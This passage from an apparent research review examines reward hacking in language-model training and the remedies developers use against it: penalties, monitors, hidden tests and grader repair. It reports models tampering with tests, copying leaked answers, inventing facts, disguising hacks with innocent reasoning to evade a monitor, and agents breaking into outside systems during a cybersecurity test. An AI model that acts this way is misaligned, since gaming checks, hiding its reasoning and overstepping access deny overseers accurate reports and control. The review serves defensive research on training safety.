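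Stronger penalties suppressed more hacking but also led to more adaptation. Half the usual penalty did not help, because hacking still increased the model's reward even when the monitor caught it. Doubling the usual penalty gives a caught hack a reward of −2.5, which worked well in the audits. But when Wong and colleagues doubled the penalty and made it proportional to the probe's score, four runs in ten collapsed and the model stopped giving real answers. In the example they examined, almost all the flagged responses were honest. Polinsky and Shavell note that mistaken convictions discourage people from taking part in a useful activity at all, and mistaken penalties seem to have had a similar effect here.

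Another option is to leave flagged rollouts out of the update instead of penalising them. With probes, this prevented the change in internal activity, but some runs still ended up hacking. Even with a monitor that identified every hack without error, hacking took hold in four of ten runs when the developer only removed the flagged rollouts. As in the audit experiments, rollouts that replaced the tests but also solved the problem remained, and training continued to reward them.

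Easier problems also reduced hacking. Without a monitor, all the runs became hacking runs when the model could initially solve 20 percent of the problems, but only 60 percent did when it could solve 49 percent. Hacking also started about 70 steps later on the easier set. Doubling the length of training on that set barely changed how much the models hacked, so the easier problems did more than delay it. Part of the effect is probably that each hack gets a smaller advantage when more attempts in its group pass honestly. A monitor also doesn't need to be as good when the problems are easier. If the model solves half of them, the required difference in the formula above falls from 65 to 50 points.

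### Flattery and invented facts

Replacing the tests is manipulation, but the faults in the other two environments are closer to distortion. In the medical chat, patients suggest a diagnosis that is wrong half the time. The model earns 1 point for agreeing with a physician's answer and 0.5 for a wrong answer that agrees with the patient. Reading the reply more carefully would not change the 0.5, because the reply does agree with the patient. One could still call the 0.5 a false reading if the score is meant to measure medical accuracy alone.

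The biography task is a clearer case of distortion. The reward is the sum of scores for correctness, detail and quality, with detail counted twice. The model learned to fill its biographies with invented facts. Its detail score rose from 0.30 to 0.96 out of 1, while its correctness score fell from 0.23 to 0.11. The grader recorded the errors, but the reward gave them too little weight.

Simple penalties did little in either environment. Wong and colleagues then applied what they had learned from the programming tasks. They flagged more responses, used easier problems, and either chose a more capable judge or, when the monitor was a probe, removed flagged responses instead of penalising them. The table shows how the hacking rate changed compared with training without a monitor.

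| Monitor | Flattery | Invented facts |
|---|---|---|
| Simple probe | No reduction | No reduction |
| Improved probe | −22 points | −9 points |
| Simple judge | Some reduction | No reduction |
| Improved judge | −23 points | −86 points |

These results give no evidence that monitors work better on one fault than on the other. The largest and smallest improvements both come from the biographies, and the quality of the monitor explains the difference. The probe caught only about 30 percent of the invented biographies that emerged during training. Wong and colleagues did not run the full improved package on the programming tasks, so we cannot make a direct comparison with manipulation.

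The monitor also works differently when the measure is distorted. An audit of the biography score would confirm that the model had supplied many details, few of them true. A judge that penalises invented facts helps by acting as an additional measure that gives truth more weight. Changing the weights directly worked better. When Wong and colleagues counted detail only once and used no monitor, the correctness score rose to 0.49, compared with 0.32 for the improved judge, while the detail scores were similar.

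The biographies also show that the right weights can be hard to determine. When all the components count equally, as in the version without the loophole, the models that invented facts still scored higher (1.46) than those trained with the improved judge (1.25), and the problem is visible only in the separate scores.

### When a penalty selects for undetected hacks

A penalty can encourage the hacks that escape it. Suppose again that the group of 16 from the LeetCode tasks contains four hacks and twelve failures, but the monitor recognises only two of the hacks.

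| Reward for a flagged hack | Flagged hacks | Unflagged hacks | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 (no monitor) | 1.68 | 1.68 | −0.56 |
| 0.5 | −0.37 | 2.56 | −0.37 |
| −2.5 | −1.94 | 1.94 | 0 |

Both penalties give the unflagged hacks a larger advantage than they would have without a monitor. This matters less if the monitor misses hacks at random, because a hack missed at one step may be caught at the next. With a reward of −2.5, the advantages of the four hacks add up to zero. If the monitor caught three of them, the sum would be negative, and the same penalty would discourage hacking as a whole.

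If the monitor always misses the same kind of hack, each training step makes that kind more common and the kind it catches rarer. The monitor then catches a smaller share of hacks, so the expected penalty falls even though the developer has changed nothing. In Polinsky and Shavell's formula, the rate of mistaken acquittals is fixed, but training can raise it. A heavier penalty does not reduce the remaining hacks, because the monitor never catches them.

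A penalty therefore deters hacking when a caught hack earns less reward than an honest failure, when the developer catches enough hacks to outweigh those that escape, and when a hack's chance of escaping depends little on how it looks. The ordered audits met all three conditions. They met the third because the real tests check whether the solution works. The judge and the probe did not meet the third condition.

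A developer cannot tell deterrence from selection using the monitor's reports alone, because the number of flagged rollouts falls in both cases. The regulator in Gujarat learned how unreliable the auditors' reports were only because other people repeated some of the readings. A developer can similarly run a reliable check on a sample of the rollouts the monitor has cleared.

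## Does repairing the grader or hiding its checks stop reward hacking?

Audits and monitors change the reward for a hack that has already passed the grader. A developer can instead repair the grader so that the hack no longer passes, as New York did when it had teachers from other schools mark the Regents papers. In the numerical example, a hardened score made falsification more expensive for the agent. A model in training has no such expense, so hardening has to work through the reward. Once the grader rejects a hack, the model gets only the reward it would get for an honest failure.

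Suppose a group of 16 rollouts contains four hacks, one honest solution and eleven honest failures, and the grader gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The table shows the advantages before and after a repair that makes the hacks fail.

| | Each hack | Honest solution | Each failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the repair | 1.44 | 1.44 | −0.65 |
| After the repair | −0.25 | 3.75 | −0.25 |

The repair mildly discourages hacking and more than doubles the reinforcement of the honest solution. If the group contained no honest solution, all 16 rewards would be equal after the repair and the group would contribute nothing to the update. The model therefore learns most from a repaired grader on problems it can sometimes solve honestly.

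### Isolating the grader and removing the answers

A coding agent usually works in a sandbox, a closed-off computer system where it can edit files and run programs. If the grader runs in the same sandbox, the agent may be able to change the tests or the program that runs them. If the sandbox also contains the answer, the agent may copy it.

*Maco-RL* (2026), which trains one model on several kinds of task, reports that its models were caught early on copying fixes from a project's recorded history and recovering missing functions from spare copies of the code. The team deleted the history and the copies. They also isolated the test files and restored the originals, so that an agent's changes to the tests could not affect its score.

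A large training run can need many repairs. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes training teams of agents in 147 environments (sets of tasks with their sandboxes and graders). The developers audited the environments before training, but still merged 305 fixes into 114 repositories of environment code during the run. Some of the faults were in published environments, including one that revealed the names of hidden tests in its feedback.

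The Avalon developers assume that an agent can change almost any file in its sandbox, so they keep the reference answers on a separate server and add hidden tests to the sandbox only when they grade a submission. They also compare the sandbox's files, from outside, with a record made at the start. They decided against relying on isolation alone because it only limits what a submitted program can do while it runs, and the program could still consist of memorised answers.

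### Rounds of attack and repair

Developers can't foresee every weakness in a grader, so some have models attack it to find them. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes several rounds of such attacks before training. Confirmed hacks then stayed below 2 percent of rollouts throughout training, although the developers also set the reward for those hacks to zero.

Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, tested whether a weaker model could protect graders against stronger models. They first asked three models to cheat on 1,860 tasks from five command-line benchmarks, without showing them the graders' code. At least one attack succeeded on 409 tasks (22 percent).

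Their method first moves the grader into its own sandbox and copies over only the files it needs for scoring. A weaker model, such as GPT-5.6-Luna, then attacks the grader while able to see its code. If the attack succeeds, the same model proposes a repair. The method accepts the repair only if known honest solutions still pass, a fresh attempt without help still solves the task, and a review finds that the repair has not changed the task. The next attack targets the repaired grader.

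The table shows how often Claude Opus 5, a stronger model, succeeded against different versions of the graders for 102 tasks. The last column shows how often it passed when it had no instruction to cheat.

| Version of the grader | Attacks without hints | Attacks with published exploits | Attacks with the grader's code | Ordinary attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.9% | 95.4% | 99.3% | 93.1% |
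| Isolated | 30.1% | 18.3% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Isolated, one repair | 24.5% | 15.4% | 83.3% | 93.8% |
| Isolated, up to 15 rounds | 12.1% | 5.2% | 63.1% | 91.2% |
| Up to 15 rounds, not isolated | 33.3% | 82.0% | 92.8% | 91.2% |
| Isolated, up to 15 rounds, repairs not validated | 7.5% | 4.9% | 57.5% | 71.2% |

Isolation blocked most of the published exploits, but it hardly hindered an attacker who could read the grader's code. Repeated repair helped more against that attacker, which still succeeded in 63 percent of its attempts, so much of the protection still depends on keeping the code secret. The last row shows that repairing graders without validation made them slightly harder to cheat but lowered the pass rate on ordinary attempts by 20 points compared with validated repairs, because some graders had begun to reject legitimate solutions.

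These results measure the opportunity to hack, not what a model would learn from training with the repaired graders. The attackers were told to cheat, which a model in training normally is not. But training gives a model many more attempts and reinforces any hack that works. Zeng and colleagues leave the effect on training to future work.

### What hardening leaves open

In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), the Qwen Team reports how its Qwen models behaved after it hardened their training environments by removing later changes from each project's history and switching off network access for tasks that did not need it. The team calls these measures insufficient on their own.

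The Qwen Team distinguishes between wrong solutions that pass because the tests are incomplete and passes that an agent gets by exploiting a leak or interfering with the tests. This resembles the distinction between distortion and manipulation, but the second group includes passes from copied fixes, which are false readings only for some purposes.

In the hardened environments, about 60 percent of rollouts passed. The pass rate was 57 percent among the 21 percent of rollouts that searched the project's history, 41 percent among the 8 percent that tampered with the grading program, and 72 percent among the 4 percent that found a finished solution elsewhere. The Qwen Team concludes that hardening reduced the gain from the leaks it closed, but not from active searches for new ones. The low pass rates are weaker evidence than the team suggests, because a model may tamper mostly when a task is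 too hard for it.

The Qwen Team added a monitor that checked each rollout's commands, file edits and network access, and penalised suspicious ones. Reviewers regularly examined new rollouts and updated the monitor's list of suspicious patterns. Averaged over three benchmarks, the share of rollouts that passed the tests but triggered the monitor fell from 28.6 to 0.6 percent, while the share that passed without triggering it rose from 40.2 to 60.5 percent. The total pass rate fell from about 69 to 61 percent, so a developer who looked only at the tests would have thought the monitor had made the model worse. The same monitor imposed the penalties and counted the hacks, so these figures don't measure how many hacks it missed.

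The Qwen Team also tried to remove tasks whose instructions were unclear or whose tests did not match the instructions. A model judged each task after exploring the software and reading the tests. When the model also saw the correct fix, human reviewers confirmed about 76 percent of the tasks it marked as well matched, and it found 87 percent of the tasks that were well matched. Training on the selected tasks improved results on two benchmarks and made little difference on a third. This is a remedy for distortion, because it discards measures that reward the wrong behaviour.

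### Hidden tests

A hidden test still influences a model if its result enters the reward, because training then reinforces code that passes, even though the model never reads the test. If the result is kept out of the reward, the developer can use the test to measure how often the model hacks, but the test does not discourage hacking.

In the leap-year task, the model could see two tests, for 2023 and 2024. Suppose the developer adds a hidden test for 1900 to the reward and keeps another, for 2000, out of it. A function that only checks divisibility by four fails the test for 1900, so training discourages it. A function that accepts years divisible by four but not by 100 passes all three tests in the reward, yet wrongly rejects 2000. The reserved test reveals this mistake, but training still reinforces it. The developer could add 2000 to the reward, but would then need another reserved test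 as independent evidence.

Reusing a hidden test also makes it less effective. If a task appears ten times in training, with 16 rollouts each time, the same tests grade 160 attempts. Training can gradually favour code that suits those tests, just as teachers learn which questions examiners repeat.

*ImpossibleBench* (2025) measures the effect of hiding tests from agents. Its tests contradict the task's instructions, so an agent can pass only by ignoring the instructions or cheating. Hiding the tests reduced the cheating rate to nearly zero, but agents also did worse on the original, solvable tasks, presumably because they could no longer use the tests to find their mistakes. Making the tests read-only restored performance on the original tasks and stopped agents from editing the tests, but did not stop them from writing code that treated the tested cases as exceptions.

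A developer can avoid some of this drawback by providing some tests and grading with others. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) does this in a benchmark of long programming projects. Many of the steps include public tests, but the grader mostly uses different cases, some of which it generates during grading. In one web page layout task, an agent passed every public test but miscalculated the size of certain elements. The public tests had two cases of that kind, and the hidden tests had 22. The hidden tests caught the mistake because they covered more of the job, as an additional measure would, and not because they detected tampering.

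Other benchmarks use hidden tests only to measure hacking. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 large programming tasks, from a small file reader to an operating system. The visible tests checked each feature separately, while the hidden ones checked whether the features worked together, as the instructions required. Every model passed nearly all the visible tests. The difference between the visible and hidden pass rates was larger for bigger projects, and in the worst tenth of runs it grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in code. More rounds of revision did not reliably reduce the difference, because the agents were revising to pass the visible tests.

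Zhao and colleagues call this difference the reward hacking gap, but part of it may be honest failure. The gap was smaller for more capable models, as one would also expect if weaker models had simply failed to make the features work together. *Countdown-Code* warns that passing the visible tests and failing the hidden ones is not, by itself, evidence of reward hacking. Hidden tests can also miss reward hacking. In *EvilGenie*, three solutions that exploited a shortcut passed both sets of tests, because the test cases were poorly distributed and the hidden tests missed the same errors as the visible ones.

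### Repair during training

Lu, Mao and colleagues (2026) compared most of these remedies in one set of experiments in *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents*. They trained Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, for 160 steps on 256 software repositories. These came in eight families of 32, and each family had different weaknesses, such as tests the model could edit or answer files it could read. The model had already been trained on 8,000 honest examples and 3,000 examples of hacking, so that it would know some hacks from the start.

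Their own method leaves the reward for a detected hack unchanged and repairs the grader. It works in four steps:

1. The grader scores every rollout as usual.
2. Automatic checks look for signs of hacking in what a passing solution does, such as changing the tests or reading answer files. They also run the solution again in a clean sandbox.
3. If the checks find something, a larger model, Qwen3-32B, proposes a repair. The method accepts it only if the task and its existing tests stay the same, the suspected hack fails, and known honest solutions pass.
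4. The repaired grader replaces the old one for later steps. In one version of the method, repositories with the same weakness receive the same repair.

A detected hack still earns its reward, so the model gains nothing at that step by disguising it. The repair also depends on what the code does, not on how the model explains it. After the repair, the hack fails, and its advantage is negative whenever another rollout in the group solves the problem, as in the group of 16 at the start of this section.

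The first column of results in the table below gives the average share of training rollouts that passed the tests with a wrong solution. The other two columns come from 120 tasks held out of training, whose weaknesses nobody had repaired. A task counts as solved if at least one of eight attempts was correct.

| Remedy | Hacks in training | Hacks on held-out tasks | Held-out tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
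| None | 36.9% | 83.0% | 21.7% |
| KL penalty | 30.5% | 79.4% | 22.5% |
| Penalty, monitor reads reasoning and code | 39.6% | 86.9% | 24.2% |
| Penalty, monitor reads only code | 0.25% | 0% | 39.2% |
| Penalty, execution checks | 0.14% | 0% | 38.3% |
| Removing flagged tasks | 44.6% | 89.4% | 21.7% |
| Leaving out flagged rollouts | 0.23% | 0.1% | 40.0% |
| Ordered audits, 30 percent budget | 0.17% | 0% | 40.0% |
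| Repair before training, task by task | 37.2% | 84.7% | 20.8% |
| Repair before training, repairs shared | 0.05% | 0.3% | 41.7% |
| Repair during training, task by task | 0.30% | 0.2% | 44.2% |
| Repair during training, repairs shared | 0.06% | 0% | 46.7% |

Before reinforcement learning, the model solved 24.2 percent of the held-out tasks. Training without a remedy therefore produced a model that hacked most of the time and was no better at programming. Hacking was rare for the first 50 steps and became dominant at about step 72. The KL penalty delayed this by only 11 steps.

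The monitor that read the model's reasoning failed because the model learned to give innocent explanations, such as describing its use of leaked answers as a way to make the program faster. After step 67, the monitor detected fewer than 1 percent of hacks. A monitor given only the code, without comments, could not fail this way, but it wrongly flagged 5.6 percent of correct solutions.

Removing every task with a flagged rollout worked no better than using no remedy. If a detector wrongly flags 2 percent of correct solutions, a task with 16 correct solutions has a 28 percent chance of removal each time it comes up. By step 55, this method had discarded 251 of the 256 repositories.

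### Why some penalties worked

Several simpler remedies worked almost as well as online repair, which repairs graders during training. A penalty based on execution checks almost eliminated hacking, as did leaving flagged rollouts out of the update. The penalty's effect may seem surprising, because it only reduced a hack's reward to zero, the same as for a failure. In the audit experiments by Li and colleagues, taking back the gain in this way did not reliably stop hacking, even when they audited every pass.

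Two differences probably explain the contrast. The execution checks flag interference with the tests even if the solution is correct, whereas under Li and colleagues' audits such rollouts kept their reward. The penalty also applied from the start, when hacks were rare, while Li and colleagues began with a model that already hacked often.

A penalty that catches every hack produces the same advantages as a repaired grader. The two remedies differ mainly in their errors. The execution-based penalty gave zero reward to some correct solutions that were too slow to finish in the clean sandbox. It zeroed the reward of more than ten times as many correct solutions as hacks. Under online repair, the same checks raised 448 false alarms in two runs with 29,709 correct passing solutions. None of these alarms led to a repair, because no fair change to the grader could reject one correct solution and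 still accept the others.

This may explain why online repair led to the highest accuracy, but the comparison is uncertain because Lu and colleagues ran each arm only once, all with the same random seed. Their confidence intervals and significance tests come from resampling the held-out tasks, so they measure how much the results depend on the choice of tasks but not how much they would change if the training were repeated. The interval for the best arm runs from 37.5 to 55 percent, and the interval for the execution-based penalty runs from 30 to 46.7 percent.

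The advantage of online repair over the penalties may not be reliable, because a variation tested in the same study changed the results by about as much. When each repair took effect 50 steps late, hacking in training was still only 0.38 percent, but the model solved 39.2 percent of the held-out tasks instead of 46.7 percent. Either the delay was harmful for some reason other than hacking, or results vary this much from run to run. On another 64 tasks, with kinds of weakness that never occurred in training, online repair and the penalty from the code-only monitor both produced correct solutions in 54.1 percent of attempts, with no hacks.

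This kind of variation is unlikely to explain differences as large as those between nearly complete success and failure. But the differences come from a small model that had already seen examples of hacking and answered Python tasks in a single turn, and the inventors of the winning method ran the study. The results may not carry over to larger models that work for hours in a sandbox.

### Early and late repair

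Repairing the graders before training failed when it fixed one task at a time, because the untrained model found weaknesses that led to successful repairs in only 9 of the 256 repositories. Copying six repairs to similar repositories covered 192 of them and kept hacking almost as rare as under online repair. The two families left unrepaired did not become a large source of hacks within 160 steps. In this experiment, covering many tasks therefore mattered more than repairing them during training. Over a longer run, the remaining weaknesses might have mattered more.

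Late repair was much less successful. Lu and colleagues took a model that had learned to hack during training with the monitor that read its reasoning, and applied online repair for 80 steps. The hacking rate in training fell from 88.3 percent to zero within two steps. But on the held-out tasks, which could still be hacked, the model hacked in 85.7 percent of its attempts and solved only 25.8 percent of the tasks.

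A rollout counts as a hack only if it passes, so the count could fall to zero once the graders rejected the old hacks, even if the model kept trying them. The unrepaired held-out tasks are a better test of what the model had learned, and it still hacked on those. A model that had online repair from the start did not hack on those tasks, so early repair seems to have prevented it from learning to hack.

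### A sealed grader with thin tests

In the main experiment, most of the weaknesses allowed a model to interfere with the grader or find the answers. Lu and colleagues also built 32 tasks that prevented both. The tests were read-only and ran in a separate process, the grader compared outputs strictly and counted how many tests had run, and the model's files contained no answers. The one remaining weakness was that the tests checked only two or three sample cases.

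One task asked for a function of a whole number. For numbers that are one less than a power of two, such as 3, 7 and 15, the correct result is the largest divisor smaller than the number itself. The sample tests included 3 and 7, which are prime, so the correct result for both was 1. The model wrote code that returned 1 for every number that is one less than a power of two, which is wrong for 15, where the correct result is 5. As with the leap-year function, the grader's results were accurate but covered too few cases.

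Further isolation repaired none of the 32 graders. Adding tests for boundary cases repaired 30 of them. Qwen3-32B wrote these tests, using a reference solution to find the correct result for each new case.

To find tasks that needed more tests during training, the researchers had to detect wrong solutions that passed. They generated five new inputs for a task from its description and compared the results of the solutions that had passed. If two solutions give different results for an input with one correct result, at least one is wrong, even if nobody knows which. When solutions disagreed, the larger model added tests. Solutions that share a mistake will agree, as Afrin and Shihab's judges did, so the researchers also checked for results that contradicted the description.

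The table compares three training runs of 60 steps on these tasks.

| Method | Repairs made in training | Hacks in training | Held-out tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed grader only | 0 | 22.3% | 31.7% |
| Online repair, looking only for interference | 1 | 22.2% | 35.0% |
| Online repair, also comparing solutions | 88 | 2.1% | 35.0% |

This experiment separates the two faults by removing the opportunity for manipulation while leaving the distortion in place. The first row shows that a model can still earn many undeserved passes from a grader it cannot interfere with. The second run failed because the detector checked only for manipulation and there was almost none to find, even though the repair model could write the missing tests. An audit of a true but partial score finds nothing to correct for the same reason. Hacking fell only when the researchers looked for wrong answers and extended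 the tests, which is equivalent to adding another measure.

Isolation produced zero repairs, as expected, because the researchers had chosen tasks that were already fully isolated. It is more informative that 22 percent of rollouts were still hacks. Some of those were probably ordinary mistakes, because the study counts any wrong solution that passes as a hack. In the first run, the rate was 24.2 percent in the last ten steps, only slightly above the average for the whole run. In the main experiment without a remedy, by contrast, it rose to 66 percent. Training may therefore have spread these shortcuts much less than it spread tampering.

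The fall to 2.1 percent is also stronger evidence that the grader improved than that the model did, because better tests reject wrong solutions, which then no longer count as hacks. The share of held-out tasks solved was the same with and without the comparison of solutions, and the share of single attempts that were correct rose only from 13.7 to 13.9 percent. Sixty steps on 32 tasks may be too little training for a more accurate reward to improve the model's programming, and each of these runs used a single seed.

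The study has no matching experiment with thorough tests and an open grader, so it doesn't show whether extra tests fail to stop tampering. The closest evidence is from Zeng and colleagues, who repaired graders for up to 15 rounds. Attacks based on published exploits still succeeded 82 percent of the time when the graders were not isolated, compared with 5 percent when they were isolated first. The repairs included other changes besides extra tests, but the findings fit the theory's prediction that better checks do little good if the agent can prevent them from running or change their results.

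## Which family do AI developers' own mitigations resemble?

Researchers can test one remedy at a time, whereas a company training a commercial model usually applies several at once. Companies describe these remedies in technical reports, which explain how they trained a model, and in system cards, which mainly report safety tests. These documents are good evidence of which remedies developers think are worth the effort, but they rarely show how much each one helped.

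### Xiaomi's coding tasks

In *MiMo-V2.6*, the technology company Xiaomi reports that coding made up 68 percent of the tasks in its model's reinforcement learning. When the model had to repair a fault in existing software, it repeatedly looked for the published repair. In one task it installed a newer release of the testing program pytest and read the corrected code. In others it downloaded the project's latest source or read the discussion of the original fix. Xiaomi wanted the model to work out the repair from the bug report, and a pass obtained this way doesn't show that it could.

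Xiaomi mostly dealt with this by removing the opportunity. It deleted later versions of the code, build logs, leftover patches and stored files that might contain the answer, and it blocked network access. It also told the model not to look for existing solutions. The rounds of attack mentioned earlier exposed many leaks that this clean-up had missed, and they continued until the attacking model found no more.

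Cybersecurity tasks needed a different fix. The model had to write an input that triggers a particular bug, but a complex program may crash in dozens of other ways, so the grader gives credit only if the type and location of the crash match the original bug report.

For most coding tasks, a grading agent also compares the attempts during training. If it confirms that an attempt depends on a leaked answer, it sets the reward to zero. It then ranks the remaining passes by quality and shifts some of the advantage from the worse ones to the better ones. Xiaomi calculates the advantage here as the reward minus the group's average, without dividing by the standard deviation. In a group of four containing a neat repair, a clumsy repair, a copied repair and a failure, for example, the clumsy repair might get half the weight of the neat one.

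| Basis of the advantage | Neat repair | Clumsy repair | Copied repair | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests alone | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.75 |
| Copied repair set to zero | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Quality ranking added | 0.67 | 0.33 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Setting the copied repair's score to zero is a remedy for manipulation. The clumsy repair did pass the tests, but the tests don't measure how good the code is, so the quality ranking is a remedy for distortion.

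Xiaomi added the ranking because models trained without it increasingly wrote code that suppressed errors, relaxed validation or handled compatibility problems that might not exist. Such code can pass the tests but is harder to maintain. In coding-only runs of the smaller MiMo model without the ranking, attempts rapidly grew longer and more of them hit the length limit. With the ranking, the pass rate was still improving at step 52 and the number of turns stayed roughly constant.

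For some tasks that the model often passes, Xiaomi instead writes rubrics in advance and multiplies three scores:

reward = test result × quality of the solution × quality of the working method.

A passing attempt with quality scores of 0.9 and 0.8 earns 0.72, and one with scores of 0.6 and 0.5 earns 0.3. A failing attempt earns nothing, whatever its quality scores. If Xiaomi had added the scores instead of multiplying them, the model could have concentrated on whichever was easiest to raise, as Ackermann and colleagues' small model did with its format reward.

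Xiaomi also checks the tests. A coding agent attempts each task four times, and an auditing agent compares the results with the instructions. If a wrong solution passes, the tests are probably incomplete, and if a correct one fails, they may be too strict. Finally, Xiaomi deducts reward from successful attempts that are much longer than other successful ones at the same task.

Xiaomi's training objective has no KL penalty, though it excludes parts of a rollout that the model has since become much more or less likely to produce. This limits individual updates but does not weaken the overall incentive.

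Xiaomi's figure of under 2 percent for confirmed hacks could still mean up to 500 hacks in each step of about 25,000 rollouts, and it excludes hacks the graders did not confirm. Xiaomi does not compare this figure with an unprotected run, so the contribution of each measure is unknown. A reward of zero only puts a hack level with a failure, but that may have been enough because the clean-up kept hacks rare from the start, as they were in Lu and colleagues' experiment.

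### Tasks that need a judge

About a quarter of Xiaomi's training tasks involved general tool use or visual design, where running tests cannot fully assess the work. For office work, such as analysing documents and updating a database, *MiMo-V2.6* describes rubrics that combine automatic checks with a language model's judgement. A reviewing agent reads attempts by stronger and weaker models, then revises criteria that reject good work or accept incomplete work. Some criteria also penalise changes to unrelated files, which a check of the finished document would miss. To test the rubrics against manipulation, Xiaomi writes solutions that look correct but do not complete the task.

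For websites, games and other open-ended designs, the grader first checks basic requirements, such as whether the program runs and the layout is coherent. It then compares all the designs for the same request and rewards the clearly better ones. No formula measures how attractive a website is, so Xiaomi relies on relative judgement, as the Pakistani schools did when managers ranked their teachers. When the task is to copy an existing design, Xiaomi relies mainly on measured similarity to the original.

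OpenAI's health tests include a remedy for distortion, although they assess finished models rather than train them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that a longer answer can meet more of a rubric's criteria without being more useful. OpenAI therefore deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000 on the test for clinicians' questions. Answers by GPT-6 Astra, its most capable public model at the time, averaged 3,185 characters, and the deduction lowered the score from 68.2 to 64.7. The models' prompts do not include the details of the deduction.

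### How OpenAI penalises cheating

OpenAI says much less than Xiaomi about its training methods. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) credits improvements in Astra's behaviour to changes ranging from the pretraining data to the grading in reinforcement learning, but does not describe those changes. OpenAI adds in the system card that training penalises cheating and unauthorised actions, but does not give the size of the penalty or the share of cheating it detects.

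OpenAI does report a test of whether the lesson carries over to new situations. It took some of the hardest problems from ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark in which a model must break into a target and retrieve a hidden string called a flag, and placed a second flag in a nearby system the model had no permission to attack. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, mounted a substantial attack on this decoy in 55.4 percent of attempts at the highest reasoning setting. Astra never did, and it solved 1.3 percent of the problems legitimately.

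OpenAI did not build training tasks to imitate this test, so the test is closer to a reserved one than to one whose result enters the reward. But the two models differ in many ways besides the penalty for cheating, so comparing them cannot isolate the penalty's effect. The test also covered only two decoy systems. The UK's AI Security Institute found different behaviour when it simulated hard cybersecurity tasks in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 samples when the instructions did not specify whether the internet was off limits, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly.

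Astra may also behave better when it suspects a test. Apollo Research found that the model mentioned being evaluated in about half of samples at the highest reasoning setting. Partly for this reason, and partly because it had little time, Apollo does not consider the low rates of misbehaviour in its tests substantial evidence about the model's alignment.

In another comparison, OpenAI replayed 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to its coding agent. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's responses and 73 of Sol's. Some less serious kinds of misbehaviour, including reward hacking, were also flagged less often. However, OpenAI identified misbehaviour by judging the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before acting. In separate tests, it found less incriminating information in Astra's reasoning than in Sol's, so flags may have fallen partly because the monitor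 missed more. This is less of a concern for the decoy test, because an attack is visible in the model's actions.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The incident centred on difficult ExploitGym problems. The research organisation METR judged in its *Brief independent investigation* (August 2026) that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. Keeping the scoring method secret gives little protection if the agent can break into other systems to look for it.

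OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). It isolated untrusted code more strictly, restricted network access and removed shared services that might be vulnerable. It also extended its monitoring of models that use tools. Small classifiers check the model's internal activity at every token (fragment of text) it generates, and automated investigators follow up anything suspicious. For the most serious alerts, staff are supposed to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computation used by the work it covers.

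By November, OpenAI had decided to train its frontier models without live internet access. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concludes that the incident showed why the company should not rely on sandboxes alone. OpenAI now has teams of its strongest models try to escape. The results listed in its *Securing our frontier model training environment* include escapes from hardened virtual machines, new routes to the internet and messages between agents that were supposed to be isolated.

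These changes make it harder for a model to reach the scorer and easier for staff to notice an attempt. But pausing a run teaches the model nothing unless the update also includes a low reward.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* recommended this too in September 2026. It calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. According to the summary in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers should avoid reinforcing reward hacks, have both agents and people check the training data, and adjust graders to penalise models that exploit the training environment. These recommendations do not show how far OpenAI's own training already followed them.

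### Counting the measures

The table sorts the two companies' training measures by the fault they address. The first group contains measures for tasks scored mainly by running code, along with OpenAI's measures for agents that use tools. The second contains measures for tasks scored partly or wholly by a model.

| Training | Measure | Fault | Remedy it resembles | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
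| Coding and agents | Xiaomi removes leaked answers and network access | Manipulation | Removing the opportunity | Attacker found no remaining exploits |
| Coding and agents | Xiaomi gives confirmed hacks no reward | Manipulation | Audit that takes back the gain | Confirmed hacks below 2% |
| Coding and agents | Xiaomi matches each crash to the bug report | Manipulation | Hardened instrument | None |
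| Coding and agents | Xiaomi compares tests with instructions | Distortion | Additional measures | None |
| Coding and agents | Xiaomi grades the quality of passing code | Distortion | Subjective evaluation | Longer improvement, shorter attempts |
| Coding and agents | Xiaomi penalises unusually long successes | Distortion | Additional measure | Better generalisation, no figure |
| Coding and agents | OpenAI penalises cheating | Manipulation | Audit with a penalty | None for the penalty alone |
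| Coding and agents | OpenAI trains without live internet access | Manipulation | Removing the opportunity | None |
| Coding and agents | OpenAI monitors the use of tools | Manipulation | Audit | Cost only |
| Judged tasks | Xiaomi revises strict or lenient criteria | Distortion | Additional measures | None |
| Judged tasks | Xiaomi checks for unwanted side effects | Distortion | Additional measure | None |
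| Judged tasks | Xiaomi tries false solutions on the rubrics | Manipulation | Hardened instrument | None |
| Judged tasks | Xiaomi compares designs with one another | Distortion | Subjective evaluation | None separately |

Six of the nine measures for coding and agents address manipulation, and three of the four for judged tasks address distortion. One might expect this pattern, but the counts depend on how finely one divides the measures. All four measures for judged tasks come from a single company and rely on model graders, so they provide little evidence about training on human preferences.

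The Avalon, Maco-RL and Qwen projects described earlier also mostly used remedies for manipulation, although the Qwen Team's removal of badly matched tasks was a remedy for distortion.

The type of task probably matters less than what the model can access. A coding agent works in a computer system that may contain the tests, the answers or a route to either, so developers have many routes to block. A model that designs a website usually cannot edit the judge, but it can still produce work that the judge overrates. DeepSeek chose fixed rules over reward models for reasoning tasks, which is a remedy for manipulation outside agent training.

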